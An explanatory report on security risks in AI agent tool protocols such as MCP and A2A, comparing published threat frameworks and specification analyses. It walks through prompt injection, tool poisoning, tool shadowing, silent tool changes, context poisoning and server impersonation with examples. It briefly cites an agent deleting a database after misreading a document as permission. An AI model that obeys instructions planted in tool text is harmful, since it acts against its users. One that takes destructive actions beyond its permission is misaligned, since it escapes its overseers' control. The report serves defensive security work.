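# Security risks of tool protocols that let third-party tools alter an AI agent's context and identity

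## How tool protocols connect an AI agent to third-party tools

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that can act on its output, for example by searching a database, sending an email or editing a file. A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for connecting such an agent to programs that other people have written. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

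An agent's context is all the text its model reads before producing its next output. These protocols create security risks mostly because they put text from tools in the same context as the user's own words, and often let tools act with the user's authority. A hostile tool can therefore mislead an agent about what the user said, or leave logs that would lead an investigator to blame the wrong party.

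Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single protocol to replace these connectors. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support a few weeks later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations in October 2026. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), two of the project's lead maintainers, report more than 2,500 contributors in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. The maintainers publish a new specification every six months, and the Model Context Protocol blog lists 30 March and 28 September 2027 as the next target dates.

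Adoption has grown very quickly, though the figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads in July 2026 of the protocol's software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026) reported that the company's figure was more than 700 million by late November, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier. These totals are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, a ratio that depends heavily on how low January was. Anthropic listed over 950 servers in Claude's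 directory in July, while Faisal gives more than 10,000 connectors for Claude in November, a count that probably includes servers outside the directory.

### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, describes three kinds of program: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, exchanges text with the model and enforces any consent rules. The server offers tools and may run on the user's own machine or on a stranger's computer over the internet. The client is a component of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with exactly one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients.

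Under the specification, only the host keeps the full conversation history, because a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This helps protect the user's confidentiality, but the specification sets no comparable limit on the text that servers send back. The host combines text from all its clients into a context for the model, where text from one server can affect how the model uses another server's tools.

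### A search for otters

The announcement of the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives an example request in which an application called "my-app" searches for otters. It omits the steps before and after the request, which the specification defines.

The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a definition for each one: a name (here `search`), a description in ordinary language, and a schema, a machine-readable account of the inputs the tool accepts. The schema for `search` would list one text field, `q`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows icons and "annotations", hints about the tool's behaviour that a client must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The server's operator writes the entire definition, yet model providers commonly place definitions in or beside the system message, where an application's developer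 puts standing instructions to the model. Tool poisoning exploits this arrangement by putting instructions to the model in a tool definition.

Next the user types a request, perhaps for some reading about otters. The host adds it to the context under the "user" role. A role is a label that shows whether a message came from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model reads the system message, the tool definition and the request, and produces a call to `search` with the argument "otters". This call carries the "assistant" role because the model wrote it. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled": the model can pick and invoke them without a specific instruction from the user. Before anything leaves the machine, the host can show the user a confirmation box. The *Tools* page states that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a call, which in standards writing is a recommendation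 rather than a requirement, marked by MUST.

The client now sends the request to the server over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web. The body contains the tool's name, the argument and some metadata, in this case the client's name and version. Two headers repeat the method and the tool's name so that machines along the way can route the message without reading the body. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the metadata of every request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The printed example omits both, evidently for brevity, but includes the client's name, which is optional. The request has no role, because it is a message between programs and the model does not read it in this form. It also omits the user's sentence, the earlier conversation and any indication of whether a human approved the call.

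The server runs its search and returns a result, say a list of three articles. The server assembled the list, but other people wrote the titles and summaries in it, and the server may have no way to identify them. The host inserts the whole result into the context under a single label, which is "tool" in OpenAI's interface and "function" in Gemini's. The model then reads the whole context again and writes its answer to the user under the "assistant" role. The specification requires servers to sanitise what they return (MUST) but only recommends that clients validate it before passing it to the model (SHOULD), so if the server is hostile, the stricter duty falls on the attacker.

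The host and the server end up with very different records of this exchange.

| Step | What the host can log | What the server can log |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the definition | The definition as it arrived, and when | A request for the tool list, with the client's stated name |
| The user's request | The user's exact words and account | Nothing |
| The model's choice | The context, the proposed call and any approval | Nothing |
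| The call | The request as sent | The tool, the argument "otters", the client's stated name and the holder of any access token |
| The result and answer | The result as received, and the final answer | The result as sent, and any other systems it contacted |

Both clients and servers can keep records of tool calls, though the protocol only recommends that clients log tool use for audit. The project's release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a standard way to link these records with an optional trace identifier, which follows a call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts. The identifier helps an investigator match entries, but it doesn't prove that either party recorded them honestly.

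A shopping tool has to keep track of the basket between calls. The July 2026 redesign removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to keep state now issues a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls so that the server can find the stored state. The handle therefore passes through the model's context. The *Tools* page advises servers with authentication to check on every call that the caller has a right to the handle. On servers without authentication, anyone who holds the handle can use it.

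A tool's definition can change after a user approves it. A server that declares support for change notifications should announce when its tool list changes, and clients may keep an old copy of the list for a period the server sets. If a product does not ask for consent again, the user's approval covers text the user has never seen. Security frameworks call this a silent tool change.

### What the model actually reads

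The host stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Before the model receives the conversation, software converts the list into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence includes markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. Models are trained to give a system message more weight than a tool result, but this learned tendency can fail.

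When a program tries to write to a protected file, separate code in the operating system checks the program's permissions and blocks the write if the program lacks them, whatever the file or the program contains. There is no such check between a tool result and a model's next output. If one of the otter articles contained a sentence phrased as a command, the label would identify it as coming from a tool but would not stop the model from carrying it out.

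Context integrity means that each part of the context is unaltered and correctly attributed to its source. It can fail even when the model behaves correctly. If a program attaches the "user" role to words the user never wrote, a model that respects roles will give those words too much weight. Conversely, a model may follow an instruction from a tool even when every label is correct. Better training might help with this second problem, but it cannot correct a false label. Both problems are outside the stated scope of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose documentation limits the standard to exchanging context and leaves the management of that context to each application.

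Safety filters work on the same material. A safety filter is any check that can refuse, block or hold an agent's output or action, including the refusals a model has learned in training. Some filters are separate programs that inspect a conversation or a proposed tool call. Their decisions can depend on who appears to have made a request. For example, a filter may treat a password reset request differently if it comes from an administrator rather than a web page. A filter given a false history may therefore assess that history correctly and still allow the wrong action.

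### Four identities

If the tool had deleted a file instead of finding articles, an investigator would want to distinguish between the user, who may not have wanted the deletion; the application, "my-app"; the agent (the model working under a particular set of instructions), which chose the call; and the server, which carried it out.

MCP identifies some of these four more reliably than others. The application and the server can each state a name in the metadata, but the *Overview* page warns that these names are self-reported and that the protocol does not verify them. The names are intended for display, logging and debugging, and the page advises against using them for security decisions. Two servers can also have the same name. MCP is stricter about the user's identity. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires remote servers that store information about a user to take that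 user's identity from authorised credentials where possible. The core metadata has no field for the agent.

The credential is usually an access token, which a program presents to show what it may do and for whom. For servers reached over HTTP, MCP has an authorisation framework built on OAuth, the usual web standard for letting one program access another on a person's behalf. Local servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine take their credentials from that machine's environment instead. MCP's rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards a token that was not issued for its use. The agent usually works with the user's token, so the server logs a valid action under the user's authority whether the user requested it or the model acted on text in a poisoned article.

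Investigators need an audit trail that shows who caused an action, with what authority and in what order. The server's log records the action and the authority for it. The reason for the action, if anyone recorded it, is in the host's log, and the host often belongs to a different company.

### Requests from the server

The host starts every exchange described so far. MCP also lets the server start one, which matters for security because the server then writes what the model or the user reads next.

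Sampling lets a server ask the client's model for a completion, so the server can use a language model without paying for one or holding its own API key. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes the sequence. While handling a tool call, the server replies that it needs more input and attaches a list of messages. The client should show these to the user, who can edit or refuse them. The client then passes the approved messages to the model, shows the user the output, and repeats the original call with that output attached. The server then finishes its work and returns an ordinary tool result.

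Each message in a sampling request has one of two roles, "user" or "assistant", which the server assigns. In an official code example in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, a bookshop server writes a request for a one-sentence book blurb and labels it "user", although no user typed it. This is normal use of the feature. The role indicates a message's position in the conversation and isn't evidence of who wrote it. Tool results in sampling also carry the "user" role, though the specification forbids mixing them with other content in the same message.

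Servers can also propose a system message, which the client may change or ignore without telling the server. They can attach tools that exist only for that request. When the model calls one of these tools, the server runs it and sends a new sampling request containing the history so far and the result. The server therefore supplies the record of what the model itself just wrote. Several measures limit the damage a dishonest server could do. Clients must declare that they support sampling, the specification recommends human review at each stage, and clients should not keep the list of messages between requests. The July 2026 specification also deprecated sampling and advises developers to connect their servers directly to a model provider instead.

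Elicitation lets a server prompt the user for input. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced its general availability in Claude in November 2026. A server might ask for a missing detail or for confirmation before it deletes files. In form mode, the user types the answer into the host, and the client must make clear which server is asking. Servers may not use a form to request passwords, keys or payment details. They must instead send the user to a web address to enter them, so that the secret never enters the agent's context. Since July 2026, a server may send elicitation requests only while it is handling a call from the client, so every prompt follows from something the user or the agent started.

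The same Anthropic release lets servers ship "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The feature is still in public beta. The model is meant to follow these third-party instructions, so a product cannot simply tell its model to disregard everything a server supplies.

### Agents and web pages as tools

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. The second agent publishes a description of its skills, accepts a task and sends back messages and finished work. The first agent's model then reads text that another model wrote, possibly from sources neither operator has checked.

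WebMCP puts the tools in a web page. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an emerging protocol that lets websites offer agents structured tools, so agents have less need to use buttons and menus. The set of tools can change during a visit. A page may also run scripts from advertisers and other outside suppliers, which makes it harder to tell who provides a given tool than with a single MCP server.

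### Protocol weaknesses and implementation bugs

A security problem with MCP can be a protocol weakness or an implementation bug. A protocol weakness is a flaw or missing safeguard in the rules themselves, so it affects every product that complies with them. For example, MCP does not verify client names, so any program can call itself "my-app", and careful coding in the client cannot make the name trustworthy. An implementation bug is a mistake in one product. The specification forbids clients to automatically fetch a web address from an elicitation request, so a client that did this would have a bug, which its developer could fix with an update.

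The March 2025 MCP specification, in the copy hosted by Glama (2025), told hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it also stated that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. The current *Tools* page only recommends a human check, so one host can ask for approval before every call and another can never ask, while both follow the page's mandatory rules. Testing one host therefore provides only weak evidence about the other.

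Some of these risks do not come from MCP. A model that follows instructions in a search result would also follow them if the result arrived through a private connector built in 2023, and even a perfect protocol would not fix that. A protocol can change how much outside text reaches the model and how reliably software can trace that text to its source, but such changes arrive slowly. MCP's maintainers allow at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so the deprecated sampling feature will stay in the specification until July 2027 at the earliest.

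## The threat classes in published security frameworks

A security framework sorts threats into named classes so that developers can check a system against each one. Since late 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the network company Cisco, several industry bodies and at least two groups of researchers have published such frameworks for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or for AI agents in general. Many of their threat classes are special cases of the six in STRIDE, a scheme that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 for ordinary software. STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

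Tampering means altering data without permission, and in an agent the most valuable target is its context. Spoofing means posing as someone else, as when a program takes the name of a server the user trusts. Repudiation means denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, as when a user denies making a deletion that the server logged under her valid access token. The other three STRIDE categories cover data leaks, overload, and gaining unauthorized privileges.

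STRIDE fits agents imperfectly. In conventional software, tampering usually means that data changed between its author and its reader, which a digital signature would expose. A poisoned tool definition reaches the model exactly as the server's operator wrote it, so a signature on it would be valid and the model would still read the instruction inside.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) assigns STRIDE categories to 38 threats against MCP. Repudiation appears only three times, for replayed messages, silent tool changes and agent activity that leaves no trace. Tampering appears more than five times as often. This may reflect research habits more than risk, because showing that a log would mislead an investigator takes much more work than demonstrating an altered tool description, which a researcher can do in an afternoon.

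### Six classes of threat

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions hidden in material it should only read. Tool poisoning is prompt injection through instructions in a tool's definition. For example, a recipe-search tool's description might include an instruction to praise the tool operator's cookbook in every answer. A user who asks for a soup recipe would get one, along with an advertisement whose origin the user cannot see. The search works, so a test of the tool's code would find nothing wrong.

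Tool shadowing occurs when one tool replaces another, usually because their names are identical or similar. For example, a museum's server and its gift shop's server might both offer a tool called `search`, so a question about paintings goes to the gift shop's server and returns postcards. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) attributes such mix-ups to clients that often cannot specify a unique tool or apply a strict rule for choosing between tools with the same name.

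In a silent tool change, a tool changes after a user approves it, and nobody asks for consent again. For example, a user might approve a weather tool that needs only a city name. A month later, its definition also requests a street address, and the agent supplies one from an earlier conversation. The operator may just have wanted to give a more local forecast. The NSA also describes a hostile version, in which researchers' test server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use.

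Context poisoning means planting false or misleading material in what an agent reads to affect its later answers or actions. For example, someone might edit an office's shared notes to say falsely that the whole team loves beetroot. If the office assistant saves this to its memory, it can keep ordering beetroot salad after the notes are corrected. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) divides this class into poisoning of an agent's memory and poisoning of a single conversation thread. In either case, correcting the source doesn't remove a copy the agent has already kept.

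In server impersonation, a program poses as a server that the user trusts. For example, an attacker might register "City_Library" beside the real "City-Library" and give out the wrong opening hours. The victim may never have connected to the real server, unlike in tool shadowing, where the agent has access to both the real tool and the fake one and picks the fake.

Cross-session leakage occurs when material from one user or task appears in another's session. For example, one library member's reservations might appear in the next member's chat. Microsoft's *MCP10* gives a business example in which a fault in session handling, rather than an attack, sends one company's confidential sales data to an employee of another company who had asked about something unrelated.

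Tool poisoning, silent tool changes and context poisoning are roughly forms of tampering. Tool shadowing and server impersonation are spoofing, and cross-session leakage is information disclosure. None of the six is itself repudiation, but each can make repudiation easier. After a silent tool change, for instance, a record that the user approved the tool proves little unless someone also kept the text the user saw.

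### How experts compiled the lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes "top ten" lists of software risks that rest largely on the judgment of practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe how the list for agents came about. Hundreds of people contributed, an early public draft drew thousands of comments, and a board of outside experts reviewed the text. The ten entries are:

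- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply-chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of human trust
- rogue agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues present these threat classes as drawn from experience rather than theory, but their announcement names an example for only six of them. It names none for identity abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or exploited trust.

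OWASP has a separate Top 10 for MCP, which it still described as a beta release in November 2026. Five of the entries cover tool poisoning, supply-chain tampering, prompt injection, missing audit records and over-shared context. The other five cover exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time, command injection, weak authentication and "shadow" servers that staff set up without approval.

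*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, sorts threats into twelve categories, from authentication to logging, and into three tiers by how far each threat depends on MCP. Seven threats are specific to the protocol, eight are known threats that MCP changes or amplifies, and nineteen are conventional security problems such as stolen credentials and missing encryption. The conventional threats make up more than half of the total of 34, which the abstract gives as "almost forty". The editors know the protocol well. They came from NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic, which created MCP.

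The NSA's guidance of May 2026 draws on the MCP specification, on existing implementations and on known problems. It lists eight concerns:

- access control
- insecure serialisation (careless packing and unpacking of structured data)
- poor approval workflows
- token and session security
- misconfiguration
- inconsistent behaviour
- poor or missing audit logs
- denial of service, including legitimate but overly complex tasks that exhaust a server

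Most of these eight are weaknesses in products and working practices rather than types of attack. Tool poisoning, for example, isn't one of the eight but appears in the guidance's later examples. The guidance covers silent tool changes under approval workflows.

Inconsistent behaviour is the most unusual of the NSA's concerns. Two agents can interpret the same request differently because they have different histories. One might connect a question about travel with an old email about a holiday, while another treats it as new. An attacker who can shape an agent's history can therefore lead it to an unsafe result later. A conventional security review would probably miss this, since every message could be valid on its own.

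Academic researchers have worked mostly from earlier papers. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, sorted the literature on MCP into eight security categories and cited the work behind each:

- context poisoning
- prompt injection
- unauthorised context injection
- data leakage
- cross-session contamination
- supply-chain attacks
- protocol abuse and name collisions
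- denial of service

The framework also includes four safety categories for harm that can occur without an attacker, such as a model deleting a database because it misread a document as giving permission. According to the framework, MCP blurs the line between these safety failures and security failures.

Shen and colleagues had the most explicit method. First they divided MCP into four surfaces (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They compared these candidate threats with existing frameworks and papers, merging those that shared a root cause and a point of attack. Next they discarded any candidate without documented evidence that someone had carried it out in a laboratory or a live system. Finally they grouped the remaining 38 threats by the kind of remedy each needs, which makes the grouping directly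 useful to engineers. The five groups are semantic manipulation; prompt injection; identity and supply chain; access control and "logic drift"; and data exfiltration and resource abuse.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, with examples drawn partly from Cisco's own research and testing. Its MCP list is a small part of this scheme and contains 14 threat types in four groups. Three types mislead the model into harmful tool calls, three replace or corrupt trusted tools, four give access to data that should be out of reach, and four run hidden or unauthorised code.

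The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE add 14 techniques and subtechniques that target agents, including context poisoning. ATLAS also rates each technique by the evidence for it: "feasible" if researchers have shown it to work, "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

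### Where the lists overlap and disagree

The table shows the nearest name in each list. Many matches are approximate because some lists cover attacks and others cover the weaknesses that make attacks possible.

| Class | NSA | Shen and colleagues | Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | Gaire and colleagues | CoSAI | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | In examples only | Tool description poisoning; full schema poisoning | Tool integrity threats | Context poisoning | Tool poisoning; full schema poisoning | Tool poisoning (both) |
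| Tool shadowing | In examples only | Tool shadowing; cross-server tool shadowing | Trusted agent spoofing | Name collisions | Typosquatting and confusion attacks | No separate OWASP entry |
| Silent tool change | Poor approval workflows | Rug pull | Registry compromise, in a separate supply-chain list | Supply-chain attacks | Dependency or update attack | Supply-chain entries (OWASP) |
| Context poisoning | Inconsistent behaviour | Resource content poisoning; multi-agent context hijacking | Injection and interpretation threats | Prompt injection; cross-session contamination | Resource content poisoning | Memory and context poisoning (OWASP); context poisoning (ATLAS) |
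| Server impersonation | Impersonated clients only | Identity spoofing | Trusted agent spoofing | Supply-chain attacks | Typosquatting and confusion attacks | Insufficient authentication (OWASP) |
| Cross-session leakage | Misconfiguration | Improper multitenancy | Data exfiltration and access threats | Data leakage | Improper multitenancy | Context over-sharing (OWASP) |
| Unreliable logs | Poor or missing audit logs | Invisible agent activity | Telemetry tampering, in the supply-chain list | No security category | Invisible agent activity; lack of observability | Lack of audit and telemetry (OWASP) |

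"Tool poisoning" has at least three meanings. CoSAI applies the term to the metadata, configuration or descriptions that a client receives. OWASP also includes a tool's outputs, so a hostile search result would count. The MITRE ATLAS definition, which MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* reproduces, covers harmless tools that an attacker compromises after they become part of the agent's environment, including through hidden program logic or altered descriptions. A tool that was hostile from its release fits CoSAI's definition better than MITRE's. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes MITRE's separate technique for hostile content that a tool merely retrieves.

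The term "context poisoning" is even more ambiguous. In their eight categories, Gaire and colleagues use it for instructions in tool metadata, which most other writers call tool poisoning, but earlier in the same paper they use it for harmful material that persists across tools, sessions or agents. OWASP's agentic list applies it to stored memory and to the document collections an agent searches, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Two reports of a "context poisoning attack" may therefore describe quite different events, and a defence against one might not stop the other.

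The word "shadow" is similarly ambiguous. OWASP uses "shadow server" for a server that a company's own staff run without approval, often for an experiment. Gaire and colleagues use it for a server that imitates a trusted one. An inventory of the company's servers would find the unapproved server, but catching an imitator requires a way to verify who runs a server. Tool shadowing is a third threat, and it can happen between two approved servers.

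The two lists also define identity spoofing differently. CoSAI defines it as posing as a legitimate client, or as an agent acting for one, while Shen and colleagues mainly mean posing as a server. A company that assumes both lists describe the same threat could protect only one side of the connection.

Some lists include the same threat twice. Shen and colleagues have one entry for hostile instructions in files and web pages that tools return, and another for hostile instructions in external data that an agent reads through tools. I see no difference in root cause or point of attack, so under their own rule for merging candidates, the two should be a single entry.

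Some entries overlap or repeat, so the totals of 14, 34 and 38 are a poor guide to which list covers more. CoSAI lists shadow servers under three of its twelve categories. Its entry on prompt injection covers instructions in retrieved data and in tool metadata, both of which also have their own entries. Chang and colleagues file prompt injection across several agents under goal hijacking but acknowledge that it can also be used for data theft and privilege escalation.

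The frameworks' guidance on logs mostly addresses missing records. The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data, and OWASP asks for detailed, unalterable records of tool calls and context changes. Much less of the guidance addresses complete logs that attribute actions to the wrong party. CoSAI mentions this problem as a consequence of identity spoofing, which can corrupt an audit trail, and Cisco's supply-chain list includes tampering with telemetry or forensic evidence. Neither covers the case where a poisoned document prompts a tool call and the log records that call accurately.

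The lists are also partly out of date, because CoSAI, Cisco, the NSA and both groups of researchers published them before the July 2026 specification removed sessions from MCP. Their entries on session hijacking still apply to servers that run older versions. On newer servers, the closest equivalent is the theft or misuse of a state handle, which none of the lists could have covered by that name.

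### Possible threats and frequent ones

A threat taxonomy records attacks that experts consider possible, and sometimes attacks that researchers have made work, but not how often attackers use them. Even the "realized" grade in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue requires only that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. Tool poisoning has that grade in insidejob's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS entry. Because MITRE's definition includes hidden program logic, an ordinary malicious software update could meet the requirement without any model reading a hostile instruction.

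OWASP tried to account for how often incidents occur in the August 2026 edition of another list, its Top 10 for applications built on large language models. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026), said the practitioners' vote and the incident records agreed most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than its task requires.

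The practitioners may have overrated prompt injection, but the records are also biased. A vulnerability database collects flaws in particular products, including flaws that nobody has exploited, and a model's obeying a hostile web page may not count as such a flaw. Victims also can't report an attack that doesn't appear in their logs. The incident data cover AI applications in general, so they don't give a rate for MCP.

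Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because later lists borrow from earlier ones. Shen and colleagues name an OWASP document as a primary source for 21 of their 38 threats. OWASP's agentic list is the only primary source in their table for approval fatigue, in which users stop reading the requests they approve, even though this threat was supposed to have passed a test of real-world evidence. A single publication from Docker, which makes software for running MCP servers, supports nine more entries or parts of entries. Gaire and colleagues cite one 2025 paper, by Guo and colleagues, in six of their eight security categories, and Shen and colleagues also use it.

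The frameworks also share contributors. Bargury and a leader of CoSAI both sat on the expert board for OWASP's agentic list, and Bargury's company helped write the agent techniques in ATLAS. Many of Shen and colleagues' threat names match CoSAI's almost word for word, including "full schema poisoning" and "invisible agent activity". They may have taken the names from CoSAI, or both may have found them in an earlier source.

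## What analysis of the protocol specifications has found

Researchers who analyse a specification look for weaknesses in the protocol rather than bugs in its implementations. They assume every program follows the rules and ask what a dishonest participant could still do. Developers can add safeguards that the rules don't require, so this analysis cannot show how many real products are vulnerable.

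The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) both distinguish requirements (MUST) from recommendations (SHOULD) and options (MAY). *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes the MCP specification as a small core of unconditional requirements with many optional or conditional clauses, which helps very different products work together. Critics of MCP therefore often object that a safeguard is optional rather than missing.

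### Three claimed weaknesses in MCP

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) claims that MCP has three weaknesses: servers declare their own capabilities without any check, the model cannot tell a server's requests from the user's, and nothing isolates one server from another. These claims concern the specification, so readers can compare them with its text. Maloyan and Namiot also ran attacks, which succeeded about twice as often through MCP as through direct function calls.

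It is not entirely clear which text they analysed, because they cite "v1.0, December 2024" but MCP versions are identified by date. The nearest match is the first specification, which is dated 5 November 2024 in the copy from Model Context Protocol (2024).

Before July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake in which the client and the server each listed the optional features they supported. In an example from Maloyan and Namiot, the server lists sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model for a completion. Their first claim is that a server could declare only harmless features during the handshake and start sending sampling requests later.

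Their example reverses the roles of client and server. Under the first specification's sampling page, from Model Context Protocol (2024), clients that support sampling MUST declare it. A server has no sampling capability to declare, so it cannot falsify one. The client's declaration opens the feature to the server. Since a host runs a separate client for each server, it can offer sampling to one server and withhold it from another.

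A weaker version of the claim is still true, because a host that offers sampling to every server gives it to many that don't need it. This breaks the principle of least privilege (each program should have only the permissions its job requires). Nobody verifies the information a server provides about its own tools, either. But neither problem is the escalation that Maloyan and Namiot describe.

Maloyan and Namiot's second claim is largely right. In a sampling request, the server can put the "user" role on text that no user wrote, and the specification does not require the host to tell the model where the text came from. Maloyan and Namiot inspected three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found no visual indicator in any of them to help people distinguish such text from what a user wrote.

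This finding means little because the three hosts apparently don't support sampling, and so have no sampling messages to label. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, omits sampling from the features of all three. An older copy explicitly marks it as unsupported in all three, but it also credits Continue with "all MCP features", so the list isn't perfectly reliable. modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, an unofficial survey of five products' documentation, found a statement of sampling support only for VS Code. Cursor was among the other four. The inspection should have covered hosts that accept sampling requests, such as VS Code.

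Maloyan and Namiot blame the missing indicators on the specification's "silence on origin display". However, the Model Context Protocol's sampling page has recommended human review of each request and response since 2024, and the November 2025 version kept that advice. A user who reviews a request would presumably learn that a server wrote it. The advice is at the SHOULD level, so a host can skip the review and remain compliant. The specification provides no such protection for the model.

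The damage a mislabelled request could do depends on what else the model reads with it. A sampling request normally produces a separate completion and does not add a message to the user's conversation. However, earlier versions of the protocol let a server ask the client to attach context from that server or from every connected server. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the maintainers began discouraging both options in November 2025 and formally deprecated them in July 2026.

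The third claim is the strongest. Maloyan and Namiot overstate it when they write that the specification defines no isolation boundaries between servers, because MCP's architecture page says that servers should not see into one another. But that boundary separates only the programs, not the text they add to the model's context. This weakness doesn't depend on an optional feature or on a mistake by the host.

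Maloyan and Namiot accept that MCP's designers chose this openness deliberately. A user may want an agent to read a settings file through one server and query a database through another. In their tests, agents completed 94.2% of tasks with no isolation between servers and 61.8% when no data could pass between them. Agents completed 87.4% when the user was asked to approve each transfer, on the assumption that users read the requests carefully.

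They also criticise MCP for relying on the encrypted connection to protect messages, without signing the messages themselves. Signatures would help protect against a gateway that alters messages between the client and the server, but not against a hostile server that signs its own text. Maloyan and Namiot concede this limitation for AttestMCP, the protocol extension they propose.

### A state machine built from the A2A specification

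In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) mention Maloyan and Namiot's three weaknesses in their review of earlier work, but state that no previous study had analysed any single agent protocol at the level of its specification. Their analysis of A2A version 1.0.0 is much more systematic and uses a stricter test. They assume that every participant, including the attacker, obeys all MUST and SHOULD rules and turns on every optional safeguard, so no finding can depend on a protection being only recommended.

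The tool A2ABreak converts the specification into a finite-state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and the permitted moves between them. For example, a delegated task might move from "submitted" to "working" to "completed". Each move has a trigger and sometimes a condition, such as a check on who sent the message. This layout makes it easier to notice a move that lacks a check it should have.

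The tool first has a language model read the specification twice, once for definitions and once for sentences that contain words such as MUST or MAY. It merges the results and compares each statement with the original text, and people review the output before the next stage. This produced 929 statements, of which 283 described states or moves. Most of the rest concerned data formats, such as which fields a message must contain.

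From the 283 statements, the tool built a separate state machine for each of six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. It then combined the six and removed duplicates. The first version had 245 transitions (permitted moves between states), and the final version has 76, connecting 37 states.

A model then searched the finished machine for missing checks. Each candidate weakness had to include a sequence of permitted moves, a security goal in the specification that the sequence would violate, and a missing protocol feature that would have prevented the violation. A second pass tried to refute each candidate by looking for a rule that already blocked the sequence. The first three authors then reviewed the remaining candidates by hand, spending about 15 minutes or less on each.

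Five runs of the search produced 17 different candidates, of which the automated check accepted 16. Human reviewers confirmed 11 of those, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attacks. Lotfi and colleagues leave out the duplicate and report a precision of 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. Roughly a quarter of what the automated stages accepted was wrong, so the study's list of 11 depends on the human review.

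They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 73.3%, an F1 of 84.6% requires a recall of 100%. That recall can only mean that the automated check discarded no candidate the reviewers would have confirmed, because the tool did not find every weakness in A2A and nobody has a complete list to measure it against. The reviewers also developed the tool, and an outside expert might have confirmed different candidates.

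A test on other protocols suggests what the tool might miss. Lotfi and colleagues ran its first two stages on 14 protocols that already had reference state machines from other researchers. The tool recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model accepted differently worded labels as matches. It also produced many transitions that the references lacked, partly because the references follow simplified diagrams. Comparing candidates with the specification's text should catch most invented transitions, but it cannot reveal a weakness in a transition that the tool never extracted.

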